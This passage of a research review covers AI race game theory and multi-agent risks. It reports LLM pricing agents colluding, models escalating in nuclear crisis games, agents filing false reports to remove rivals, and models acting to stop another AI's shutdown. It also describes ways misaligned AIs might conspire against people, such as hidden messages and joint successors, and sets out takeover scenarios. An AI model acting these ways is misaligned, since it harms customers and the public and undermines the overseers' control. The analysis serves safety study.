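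Emery and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster, since a company that comes second may still have a dangerous system. They make overall safety a weighted average of the two players' safety levels, and the risk rises as the loser's weight goes from zero to a half. Each player bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit, so it leaves more of the caution to the other. When neither player knows either one's capability and e is 0.9, giving both players equal weight can reduce the safety they choose by 45 percent.

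Whether the AI race is decisive is hard to judge. Emery and colleagues expect high decisiveness if progress comes mainly from running known methods on more chips, and low decisiveness if researchers still have to find the right method. In a summary of the work, Emery (by then Emery-Xu), Park and Trager conclude that public knowledge seems to help at least in the early, uncertain stages. They also warn against relying too much on any single model, including their own. By late 2026, the leading companies were within weeks of each other on public tests. If the race is decisive, openness does the most harm in this model when rivals are that close.

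### Keeping pace when internal models are hidden

Players in that game choose only once, so nobody can reward a cautious rival or punish a reckless one. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms watch each other and can change speed at any time. A speed of 0 is a pause and a speed of 1 is racing. A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds, and the capability frontier is the higher of the two capabilities.

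Development carries no risk until the frontier passes a safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and the institutions that manage AI. The threshold rises at a constant speed, g, between 0 and 1. While the frontier is above the threshold, a disaster could happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. Until a disaster happens, each firm's profit rises by α for each unit of its own capability and falls by β for each unit of its rival's, where α is larger than β.

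In the racing strategy, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing strategy, firms that are level on the threshold advance together at speed g. If one is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader chooses when to wait for it. The main result is easiest to see if the rate of disasters above the threshold is a constant, λ. Let r be the rate at which firms discount future profits. For two firms that start level on the threshold, the value to each, as a multiple of its current profit, is

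- 1/(r − g(α − β)) if both pace forever
- 1/(r + λ − (α − β)) if both race forever

Pacing is worth more if λ is greater than (1 − g)(α − β). Below that cut-off, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. There is a higher cut-off at (1 − g)α. A leader that slows from full speed to g gives up that much profit growth, and above the cut-off the danger it avoids is worth more, even if its rival never slows down. Pacing is then an equilibrium and permanent racing is not. Between the two cut-offs, both are equilibria. (These results cover strategies that depend only on the firms' current positions.)

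If α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and r = 3, the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. With λ = 0.9, each firm gets 0.4 if both pace and 0.345 if both race. Both would be 16 percent better off pacing, but neither gains by slowing down alone while the other keeps racing.

So far each firm has seen the other's capability immediately. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a developer keeps a model internal for a time L before deploying it, and that rivals can observe the model only once it is deployed. A firm that is supposed to be pacing can now race in secret for that long. By the time its rival responds, the firm leads by L(1 − g), and the rival cannot close the gap because both are now at full speed.

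Pacing fails at any lag if λ is below the lower cut-off, and can survive any lag if λ is above the higher one. Between the cut-offs, it can survive only if the lag is short enough. With the numbers above, the longest tolerable lag is about 0.61 units of time if λ = 0.9 and about 0.20 if λ = 0.7. The unit is arbitrary, but the comparison shows that a shorter period of secrecy is enough to tempt firms when a race is less dangerous, because they have less to fear from starting one. Racing also remains an equilibrium at every lag, so quick disclosure makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

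Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example by letting an outside evaluator such as METR follow their research. Their model may understate the case for disclosure because it assumes that hidden AI systems create no risk until they are deployed. Real internal systems can do harm earlier, and one of those involved in Anthropic's test break-ins was an unreleased research model. But Fudenberg and Koh also assume that both firms know exactly where the safety threshold is. If companies disagreed about the threshold, each could accuse the other of racing while believing that it was pacing itself.

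### When news of a stop arrives late

When asked at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought so. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses this exchange to introduce a model in which each of two firms advances at full speed until it stops for good, and a disaster can happen only while at least one of them is still advancing.

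If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race has a limit. Past a certain level of technology, the extra profit from continuing alone no longer outweighs the danger, so a firm will stop if its rival does. Each firm knows that if it stops, the other will too, so neither goes past that level.

A delay in the news weakens this reasoning. The firm that stops first loses ground while its rival continues, and the danger continues as well. If the average delay is long enough, neither firm wants to go first, and racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium, alongside others in which both stop. In the paper's worked example, this happens when the average delay is longer than

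(λ − α + β)/(rα)

With λ = 1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and r = 0.1, the limit is 15 units of time. It is this long because racing for one unit carries a 63 percent chance of disaster, so stopping is attractive even if the rival takes years to notice. If λ is 0.6, the limit falls to 7. When detection is fast, each firm would still prefer to stop second, but the time they waste waiting for each other shrinks roughly in proportion to the detection delay.

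Faster detection can also make matters worse if the firms distrust each other. Fudenberg and Koh add the possibility that a rival would never stop. In the same example with λ = 1, each firm now believes there is only an 8 percent chance that its rival would ever stop. With an average delay of 3, two firms that are willing to stop may both do so at once, because waiting for proof that the other had stopped would be long and dangerous. With a delay of 1, the wait is short enough to be tempting, so both wait, neither stops, and every equilibrium ends in disaster. With a delay of 0.5, a firm that stops first can expect a willing rival to follow quickly, so stopping first may be worthwhile and endless racing is no longer certain.

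A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm, but in this example only when firms think there is about a 7 to 12 percent chance that their rival would ever stop.

### Warnings that reach competitors

Developers sometimes need to reveal what a model can do so that others can protect themselves. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and set up Project Glasswing to help repair them. Competitors also learned from the announcement that such a model was possible and that Anthropic had one. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) uses this case to introduce the problem of warnings that reach both the people at risk and the developer's rivals.

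OpenAI's chief executive described the presentation as "fear-based marketing", and the company soon gave more users access to its own cybersecurity programme. Public records do not show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release plans. There is better evidence that news of progress, as opposed to a safety warning, can change a competitor's research. OpenAI reported that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

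In Ding's model, a laboratory may find proof of a hazard, and it is more likely to find one if its research is advanced. It can publish a warning that proves the hazard but gives no other information about its progress. Defenders then take precautions, and a rival decides whether to speed up. The proof of danger makes rushing less attractive to the rival, but the hint that the laboratory is ahead makes it more attractive. (If the lead were too large to close, the same hint would discourage the rival.)

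Advanced laboratories lose the most when a rival speeds up, so they withhold warnings more often. A voluntary warning is therefore weaker evidence that the sender is advanced than the same finding in a compulsory report. If the rival sped up after every warning, so many advanced laboratories might stop giving them that speeding up in response would no longer benefit the rival. In that case, the rival responds to some warnings and ignores others.

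Ding illustrates this with invented numbers. Among laboratories with proof of a hazard, 70 percent are advanced, and the rival is willing to speed up if it thinks the sender is at least 60 percent likely to be advanced. The "return" in the table is what a laboratory gains from reporting, including the reduced risk of an accident and any reward from a regulator.

| | Return of 4 | Return of 7 | Return of 4, with a confidential channel added |
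|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that report a hazard | 18% | 33% | 31% |
| Other laboratories that report a hazard | 28% | 50% | 33% |
| Chance that the sender of a public warning is advanced | 60% | 61% | 60% |
| Chance that the rival speeds up after a public warning | 61% | 100% | 8% |
| Change in the probability of an accident, in percentage points | −0.02 | +0.08 | −0.16 |

A larger reward brings in more warnings but also makes the rival speed up every time, so accidents increase overall. The confidential channel lets a laboratory warn some defenders without telling its rival. About a third of the advanced laboratories that report use it, and the rival rarely responds to the public warnings that remain. An official who studied only the published warnings would see almost no difference between the three cases, because the share from advanced laboratories hardly changes.

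Ding also shows that voluntary warnings reduce the risk of an accident, even though they provoke rivals, when laboratories get no outside reward for publishing them. A laboratory without such a reward will publish only if it expects the precautions to outweigh the danger from a faster rival. This result depends on the laboratory sharing in the harm. A company that wanted to protect its own customers, but cared little about how a faster race would affect everyone else, might publish a warning that made the world less safe. The result may also not hold for a warning that attracts customers, because publicity is an outside reward.

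### Secret moves in simulation games

Role-playing games include some of the bargaining and deceit that these models leave out. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Existing groups, including AI companies, think tanks, insurers and university courses, arranged 38 of the sessions, usually with 8 to 12 players. The other five had 20 to 60 players and took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members are concerned about AI risk. At least 39 sessions included people who worked in AI development or governance, or were training to do so.

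Players form four teams, which represent two governments and two technology companies. Each turn, every team commits to its moves before learning what the others have chosen. A team can also keep its policies or research secret, in which case the facilitator works out the results in private.

Teams often used this secrecy to break their word. A company might sign a treaty against advancing AI before the safety research was complete, then continue the work privately. Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. When one did, the facilitator could ask each team in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with substantial research capacity chose to defect. A team could also secretly steal a rival's research in the final turn, which could change the race abruptly and sometimes led to attacks or hurried negotiations.

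In their games, Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that building up armed forces could be less destabilising than building up cyberattack capabilities. They suggest this is partly because armed forces grow in plain view, while teams could often develop cyber capabilities in secret. They also report that no team delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost all the games.

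These games can show how a secret project might upset an agreement, but not how likely that is. The rules invited players to act in secret and gave them goals to win, so some of the deceit came from the design. Measuring the effect of secrecy would require a matching set of games with all moves in the open, which nobody ran. Players faced no consequences outside the room for breaking a treaty, and facilitators decided the results of many moves themselves. The three facilitators had also helped design the game. They drew the lessons partly from memory and had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 sessions.

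### Capability, intention and safety effort

A developer can hide how capable its models are, what it plans to do with them, or how careful it is. The case for disclosure differs for each.

Disclosing capability helps most when rivals can respond by slowing down. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms keep to a safe pace because they expect a rival to race if it catches them cheating. In Ding's model, the same reaction is the drawback of giving a warning, because the rival has no agreed pace to protect and is only deciding whether to catch up. This is a reason for companies that are trying to hold a common pace to disclose internal capability early (a later section covers disclosure laws). Without such an arrangement, detailed scores may encourage evenly matched companies to take less care over safety. An evaluator could report the level an internal model had reached without revealing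 the methods behind it, and a developer could send details of a dangerous finding to defenders in confidence.

The case for disclosure is strongest for a company's willingness to stop if others do. In the *Racing to Ruin* example with a detection delay of 1, disaster is certain if each firm believes the chance of its rival ever stopping is less than about 11 percent, but not if they believe it is higher. But intentions are hard to prove. A chief executive can endorse a conditional pause without meaning it, and teams in Intelligence Rising often made public commitments that they broke in secret. Admitting inspectors is better evidence, because a company that planned to keep racing would have more to lose from it (a later section covers verification).

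The models are least informative about safety effort. In Emery and colleagues' game, neither player sees the other's safety level before choosing its own, even when capabilities are public. A company that could see its rival's safety level might be reassured if the rival was careful, but might copy the rival if it was careless. In Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment, players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. Sharing safety methods carries less of this danger. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest sharing safety knowledge with the leader if losing developers can also cause a disaster. Companies are less tempted to skip precautions when a shared method makes them take less time or money, and a company can share such a method without revealing how close the race is.

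## How AI systems with different owners could cause harm by dealing with one another

In the models so far, developers decide how fast and how carefully to work. Once in use, their AI systems also deal with one another. Companies and armies already use AI agents to trade assets, set prices and recommend actions to commanders, and many of the agents they deal with have other owners. These dealings can go wrong even if every agent does what its owner wants. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives a harmless example from 2011, when two simple pricing programs on Amazon kept reacting to each other until both listed a biology textbook at $24 million. Each program followed its own rule, but the combined result was a price neither seller could have wanted.

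### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort such failures into three types, depending on whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate.

In miscoordination, agents have the same goal but choose actions that don't fit together. One experiment tested this with two driving models based on GPT-3.5. One had been trained to move right to let an emergency vehicle pass, as in America, and the other to move left, as in India. Either rule works if everyone follows it. Together, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

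Conflict happens when agents with partly different goals miss an outcome that would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. War usually fits this definition, and so does overfishing. In GovSim, a 2024 test of 15 language models, agents shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Each agent gained by taking more, but the resource collapsed if together they took too much. Even the most advanced models kept the resource going in only 54 percent of cases. In such games, agents often respond to a greedy neighbour by taking more, which speeds up the collapse. The models tested in GovSim are too old to show how well the models of late 2026 would manage.

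Collusion is cooperation that harms somebody else. German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing software widely in 2017. Profit margins rose by 28 percent in areas with two competing stations, and by 9 percent across all areas with more than one. As Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, margins rose only where all the local competitors had adopted the software. This suggests that the programs were responding to each other, since a program that was simply better at pricing should also have helped a station that adopted it alone. (The next section considers whether misaligned systems might cooperate against people.)

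The same kinds of failure that make petrol expensive could be catastrophic if they involved weapons or food supplies. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as AI systems get better at communicating, except when there is no time to communicate. They don't expect conflict and collusion to become less common in the same way, because these come from the agents' incentives. A more capable agent may be better at pursuing its owner's interests at everyone else's expense.

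### Why capable bargainers can still end in conflict

Fighting destroys things that both sides value, so there is nearly always a settlement that both would prefer. Even very intelligent negotiators might not find it, for at least three reasons.

One reason is private information. Suppose that countries A and B have AI negotiators, and that the countries disagree over a gas field worth 100. If the talks fail, they fight, which costs each of them 15, and the winner takes the field. B's army is either strong, with a 70 percent chance of winning, or weak, with a 30 percent chance. B's negotiator knows which it is, but A's negotiator thinks the two are equally likely. Fighting is therefore worth 70 − 15 = 55 to a strong B and 30 − 15 = 15 to a weak B. A's negotiator can make one final offer, and B will accept if the offer is at least as good as fighting. There are two offers worth considering:

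- A can offer 55. B accepts whether it is strong or weak, and A keeps 45.
- A can offer 15. A weak B accepts, and A keeps 85. A strong B fights, and A can expect 30 − 15 = 15. On average, A gets 50.

The low offer is better for A, so there is a 50 percent chance of war. If B is strong and war breaks out, A can expect 15 and B 55. Both would have done better with a split of 40 for A and 60 for B.

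The low offer is A's best choice whenever the chance that B is weak is above about 43 percent, so a more intelligent negotiator with the same information would make the same offer. B's negotiator can't prevent the war by announcing that B is strong, because a weak B would make the same announcement to get 55 instead of 15. B could try to prove its strength, but showing A where its forces are might make them easier to defeat.

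AI systems may be able to get around this problem in ways that people can't. Hammond and colleagues describe proposals in which agents inspect each other's code, or reveal a secret only once they are guaranteed not to end up worse off for it. Most of this work is still theoretical.

Another reason is that the parties may be unable to commit to a deal. Suppose that A and B know everything about each other's armies, but B has a 30 percent chance of winning this year and will have a 70 percent chance next year. Fighting now is worth 55 to A and 15 to B. Both would prefer a permanent deal that gave 70 to A and 30 to B. But next year, B could threaten to fight unless it received at least 55, which would leave A with no more than 45. A therefore does better by attacking now. B's negotiator may sincerely promise to respect the deal, but its owner can replace it with one that won't. Rapid progress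 in AI could make this problem more common, because a country that expected its rival to have much better military AI within a year would have a reason to attack first.

Binding commitments can also be dangerous. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021) describes a hypothetical case in which two countries each use an AI system to monitor the other's weapons. To deter an attack, each country sets its system to retaliate with all-out destruction. One system malfunctions, wrongly detects an attack, and starts a war that kills everyone. In another version, people make the final decision, but under publicly announced orders to retaliate if the system reports an attack, so the war still happens.

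Negotiators can also fail because they disagree about what is fair. Suppose two companies would gain 100 in total by sharing a power line. One paid 70 percent of the building costs, and its negotiator will not accept less than 70. The other's negotiator considers an equal split fair and will not accept less than 50. Their demands add up to 120, so both companies get nothing. This can happen even if neither side has secrets and any contract would be enforceable. A negotiator has good reason to refuse unfair offers, because one that accepted anything better than nothing would be easy to exploit. But several ideas of fairness are reasonable, and developers working separately may choose different ones.

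### Experiments with pricing agents

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for competing companies in a simulated market. They told each agent to maximise its own company's long-run profit, said nothing about cooperating, and let the agents communicate only through their prices. Ordinary competition in this market leads to a price of 1.47, while a monopolist that owned both companies would charge 1.92.

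The researchers tried two sets of instructions, with 21 runs of 300 rounds each. Both led to prices above the competitive level. The average price was 1.69 when the instructions mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Prices were higher, and profits were close to a monopolist's, when the instructions simply repeated the emphasis on profit. An owner could easily choose the second version without thinking of collusion.

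The agents' written plans suggested that they were trying to avoid starting a price war. To test whether this affected their behaviour, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agents then set substantially higher prices, so trying to avoid a price war was at least part of the reason for their high prices.

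In February 2026, the researchers repeated the profit-focused version with GPT-5.2, again in 21 runs. The average price was 1.79, and profits were 43 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The newer model still kept prices high, but it captured less of the possible profit than GPT-4 had.

Collusion is often less stable when the sellers differ. Keppo and colleagues ran a similar market, mainly with agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model. They made some agents patient by telling them to maximise profit over a long period, and others short-sighted. They also varied the data, the type of algorithm and the number of sellers:

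| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| One patient agent and one older type of learning algorithm | 2–8% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
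| Five patient agents | 3% |

A difference in model size hardly mattered, because the larger model set the price and the smaller one followed. Adding sellers eventually lowered prices, but three agents charged more than two agents did.

Four sellers can still collude, depending on which models they use. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested 11 combinations of cheap models in markets with four sellers, running each combination 20 times for 200 rounds. The sellers had a strong incentive to undercut each other. If all four charged the monopoly price, each earned 0.20 a round, but one that cut its price to 1.50 could earn 0.34 while the others fell to 0.08. Even so, four copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 captured 79 percent of the extra profit available from collusion, and four copies of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 72 percent. A DeepSeek model captured 24 percent. GPT-5-nano captured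 none because its prices drifted above the monopoly level, which drove customers away.

Using models from different companies did not reliably protect customers. Markets that mixed Gemini with other models were more collusive than markets where every seller used the same one of those models, because Gemini started with high prices and the others followed. Claude and DeepSeek then charged slightly less than Gemini and earned more. A regulator looking for the most profitable seller would therefore miss the one that pushed prices up, and punishing only that seller would not affect those that gained most.

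The information that agents receive can matter as much as the choice of model. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a market in which customers always buy from the cheapest seller. In one arrangement, agents saw the full history of prices, including their rival's, and set a new price every round. Prices stayed high, and customers kept only 15 percent of the gains from trade. Customers kept 95 percent in another arrangement, where agents saw a summary of their own results and changed their pricing plan every 25 or 50 rounds. These figures come from 5 runs of the first arrangement and 10 runs of each version of the second.

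To find out which difference mattered, the researchers changed one feature at a time in a market with less direct competition, with five runs for each change. Hiding the rival's price, or replacing the full history with a summary, roughly halved the amount by which prices exceeded the competitive level. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, companies can more easily agree to slow a dangerous race if they can see what their rivals are doing. Pricing agents also cooperate more easily when they can see each other's prices, but their cooperation raises the prices customers pay.

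### Experiments with simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival countries with nuclear weapons. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. In every turn, both models announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Their options ranged from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack.

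No model ever gave in or withdrew, though they sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to comply. Conflicts escalated faster when both sides had a record of doing what they said, which is the opposite of what deterrence is supposed to achieve. Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare but did happen.

A model's behaviour also depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 could seem passive in games without a deadline, and it lost all four of them. It won six of its eight games with a deadline, and was willing to use nuclear weapons to avoid losing. A government that had tested it only without a deadline might have thought it was a cautious adviser.

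The win rates are unreliable because there were so few games. The design also encouraged escalation, since every game ended with a winner and Payne included random accidents that could replace a chosen action with a more aggressive one, but never a milder one. Other experiments had similar results, though. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which language models controlled eight simulated countries, and all five models tested escalated at least some of the time, even from a neutral start. Another study, which Payne cites, found that models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis.

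### Newer models and what the games leave out

None of these experiments used the strongest models of late 2026. Lee chose each company's cheapest model and kept its reasoning to a minimum, and Payne's games included Claude Sonnet 4, which is several generations old. Bichler and colleagues came closest to testing more recent models when they put two GPT-5.6 Terra agents in a market together. With reasoning switched off, both agents charged the highest possible price almost all the time and shared the profit equally. With a medium level of reasoning, prices stayed high but one agent took 96 percent of the profit. The researchers ran each version only once, so the difference may be due to chance. Still, these results show no sign that better models stop colluding on their own.

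Laboratory games may underestimate collusion because they usually prevent agents from talking to each other. Fish and colleagues mention an experiment by the company Andon Labs in which models could communicate and did so to collude. The games may also overestimate the harm, because new competitors can't enter the simulated markets when prices are high, and no manager can notice something odd and switch an agent off. The nuclear games have no allies, parliaments or advisers to urge restraint, and nobody dies if a model chooses badly.

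### Competition among automated firms

People, markets and laws are also the main reason to doubt a much more extreme scenario, in which ordinary business competition leads to human extinction. Critch calls it the "Production Web". It begins with software that helps managers run companies. The software improves until it can replace most managers, and companies that keep people in charge fall behind because they are slower. Automated companies trade more and more with one another, until together they can mine, build and manufacture without outside help. They sell people plenty of cheap goods, so few people object. Eventually, they no longer need human workers or customers, and they use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need to survive.

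Critch tells several versions of this story. In one, companies automate management first, and in another they start with engineering. Banks may lose the automated companies' business because they are too slow, or they may become automated themselves. The ending is the same whichever company or system takes each step, because competition rewards whoever produces more. Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process" and compares it to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. If one company slowed down or one AI system were shut off, a competitor would take its place. Critch therefore argues that people need to reduce the pressure to compete as well as make each system safe.

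An obvious objection is that owners, customers and governments would stop this long before the oxygen ran out. Shareholders need oxygen too, so software that served their interests would not use it up. It would warn them of the danger, and they could tell it to change course or ask for new laws. Keeping people alive would also be cheap in a rich, automated economy, and companies that paid for it would fall behind very slowly. Suppose that most companies reinvest 99 percent of their income, while one group reinvests 95 percent and spends the rest on human needs. If both earn the same return, this group will have grown about 6,900-fold by the time the others have grown 10,000-fold. On this view, the story only works if the software is misaligned in the usual sense. Critch's description leaves room for this, since the companies' real goals are the opaque result of training.

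Critch replies that competition weakens each of these safeguards. If a board insists on reviewing every important decision, its company becomes slower than its rivals. Every board might prefer that all of them slow down, but a company that did so alone would fall behind, as in the AI race models. Customers have little reason to complain about cheap goods. Cases are hard to bring under competition law, which in the United States focuses on harm to consumers. Countries with strict rules lose business to countries with loose ones. By the time the danger is obvious, people depend on the automated companies for their basic needs, and shutting them down could mean a civil war.

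This explains well why owners and governments might react late, but less convincingly why they would never react, because a shortage of food or clean air would give almost everyone a reason to act. For the story to end in extinction, people would have to lose the ability to intervene before they saw the need, or ignoring human needs would have to bring a far greater advantage than in the calculation above.

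Some experiments have tested whether rules can restrain agents that are competing for profit. Lee describes a study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which pairs of agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI decided how much of two products to sell. Telling the agents not to collude did not reduce collusion, but an outside enforcement system did. Keppo and colleagues, however, found that GPT-5-mini did respond to instructions to avoid collusion, so their effect may depend on the model and the wording. Enforcement looks more dependable, but an enforcer must be able to follow what the agents are doing. In the Production Web, regulators lose that ability early on, when the companies begin to trade faster than anyone can audit them.

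## Whether rival AI systems would hold each other in check

If AI systems become too fast for people to supervise, other AI systems might do some of the supervising. For example, a bank's AI could refuse a suspicious transfer from another company's AI and alert the police. Governments have long relied on rival states to restrain one another, and some researchers expect a similar balance of power among AI systems. Others expect the systems to make deals with each other at people's expense.

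### The case for several systems

When there are several AI systems, the others may be able to correct one that fails. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that a single aligned system, meaning one that pursues the aims people intended, is a single point of failure, because nothing else can correct it if its alignment is subtly wrong or the world changes in ways its training did not cover. The paper also gives the opposing view, that one well-aligned system would be easier to make safe than a crowd of systems that nobody understands, but this assumes that the single system is well aligned.

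Having several systems also gives developers several attempts at alignment. Most alignment methods have come from trial and error, and researchers in 2015 could hardly have designed a method for GPT-4 without seeing a model like it. If the first very powerful AI is flawed but cannot take over, its developers can study the flaw and avoid it in the next one.

Well-behaved AI systems could also expose bad ones. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes whistleblower agents, which earn a reward when they report collusion and an overseer confirms it. They would not have to be right every time, because even a moderate risk of exposure can deter collusion. A reader's comment on *Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that when two AI systems debate by pointing out each other's errors to a human judge, the debate is more convincing if their designs are unrelated,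 because they are then less likely to be colluding.

The same comment suggests that people could keep some bargaining power even if they were unable to defeat either of two very powerful AIs, because they could still decide which one won a conflict by taking a side. According to the essay itself, the people in charge are also a concern, because an organisation with sole control of advanced AI would attract ruthless candidates for its top jobs and could permanently impose its values on everyone else.

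In a draft paper, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare humanity to a small state that gains influence by joining an alliance. They imagine that each new powerful AI has a 10 percent chance of being aligned. If one AI ends up in control, people have a 10 percent chance of a good outcome. If there are very many AIs, about a tenth of them will be aligned and can act as people's advocates. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that many systems are safer than one.

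Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's conclusion depends on how many aligned systems people need as advocates. With five systems, the chance that at least one is aligned is 41 percent, but the chance that at least three are is below 1 percent. They also warn that people could become "civilian casualties" of a long conflict between AIs, even if many of the AIs were aligned. For example, two systems fighting over power stations could leave a city without electricity, even if neither intended to harm its residents.

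### Tests of AI systems checking one another

*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tested whether good agents could remove bad ones in simulations of social media marketing, competition between chatbots, and fishing. Half the agents in each simulation were bad. Some of the bad agents came from training a model on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations. Any agent could report another for breaking the rules, and in the simplest version every reported agent was removed.

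In the marketing and chatbot simulations, the bad agents made false reports to get rid of competitors, and good agents disappeared nearly as fast as bad ones. The fishing simulation went better. Greedy neighbours left fewer fish for everyone, so even bad agents had a reason to report them truthfully.

The most reliable version used a small AI model to check reports and gave each agent a reputation score of

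(2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f))

where v is the number of the agent's reports that the checker confirmed, f is the number it rejected, and k sets the size of the penalty. Every agent starts at 0.67. If k is 3, one confirmed report raises the score to 0.75, while one false report lowers it to 0.33 and a second lowers it to 0.17. Reports from agents with low scores count for less. This version came first or second in 11 of 12 combinations of simulation and type of bad agent. Good agents can therefore expose bad ones, but here they needed a checker that the bad agents did not control. A more capable system might try to deceive the checker, which Ye and Steinhardt did not test.

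Bad agents can also sway honest ones. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) had groups of 12 agents decide whether to dismiss a security alert or pass it to a person. They then replaced some of the agents with ones that always chose to dismiss. On a borderline alert, the honest agents' average probability of choosing to dismiss was 61 percent with two bad agents in the group and 68 percent with five. After the researchers removed the bad agents, the group's average returned to near its original level.

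The damage may sometimes outlast the agents that cause it. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), a stubborn minority could push a group of 50 agents past a tipping point, and the group could stay misaligned after the minority left. Magistrali and Shani's instructions rewarded agents for matching their partners, which made the agents easier to influence. Their agents also all ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. They found that sharing reasons was a partial defence. A moderate attack raised dismissals of another alert by 21 percentage points when agents saw only each other's decisions, but had no clear effect when they could also read the honest agents' reasons.

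A majority of sound AI systems also can't do much if they are reluctant to act against another AI. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, all eight models acted to protect another AI from shutdown, although nobody had told them to.

### Whether misaligned systems would ally against people

Systems with different goals may be as misaligned with each other as they are with people. Some people therefore hope to play them off against one another, for example by rewarding each system for reporting the others. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, an essay by Ruthenis, argues that this would fail. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the mental work people can.)

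The essay first describes ways superintelligent systems might conspire. If good reasoners tend to reason alike, each system could predict what the others would do and act as if they had made an agreement, without sending a message. The systems might inspect each other's code and build a joint successor that pursued a weighted mix of their goals. Or they could hide messages in ordinary text. All these deals would exclude people, because people could not predict the systems' reasoning or prove their own intentions in the same way.

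Ruthenis considers these possibilities plausible but unnecessary to the argument. Powerful parties that hate each other often still exploit weaker ones together, because they can negotiate with each other faster and more often. In the essay's example, a tribe meets two rival colonial powers and offers to help one of them trap the other. The two powers meet with each other much more often than with the tribe. The power that received the offer uses it as a bargaining chip, the other works out the plan and makes a better offer, and together they cheat the tribe.

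A reply below the essay objects that some systems would probably be partly aligned. Those systems could form a coalition around their shared concern for people, much as the Allies did around democracy in the Second World War. Misaligned systems might then form their own, but people would have powerful systems on their side. This is a good answer if enough systems are partly aligned, but it does not help in the case Ruthenis has in mind, where none of them cares about people.

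The colonial comparison is also disputable. European powers fought each other constantly, and some Native American peoples did much better than others, perhaps partly because of the side they chose. But most of the peoples that did better still lost their land.

Whether an AI would side with people against a rival AI depends on what it would gain and lose by doing so. Suppose that two AI systems each control 40 percent of the world's resources and people control 20 percent. If one AI joined people to defeat the other and they shared the gains equally, it would gain 20 percentage points. If it joined the other AI against people, it would gain only 10. So it should prefer people as allies, unless it would lose at least 10 points more by fighting the other AI than by fighting people. That is quite possible, because the other AI is the stronger opponent. People would also have to trust their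 ally after the victory, when it would control 60 percent of the world's resources.

Developers could make conspiracies harder by limiting what systems remember and whom they can contact. A system that reviews one patient's treatment and then forgets the case has little opportunity to negotiate. But customers want agents that work for hours, remember earlier steps and deal with other companies' agents, and a developer that refuses to sell them will lose business.

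### The polarity problem

A balance of power requires several powerful systems to exist at the same time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use the term "polarity problem" for the question of how likely a single AI is to end up in control. The first very powerful AI, or its owner, might stop everyone else from catching up. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), whoever had a decisive strategic advantage could use it to shut down all other AI programmes by force.

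Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's basic model has two AIs. The second becomes powerful some time after the first, and this delay is the lag, L. The first needs time A to prepare an attack that would permanently disable a rival with no defence. The second needs time D to build a defence, so its defence is ready at L + D. The first AI can therefore eliminate the second if

A < L + D

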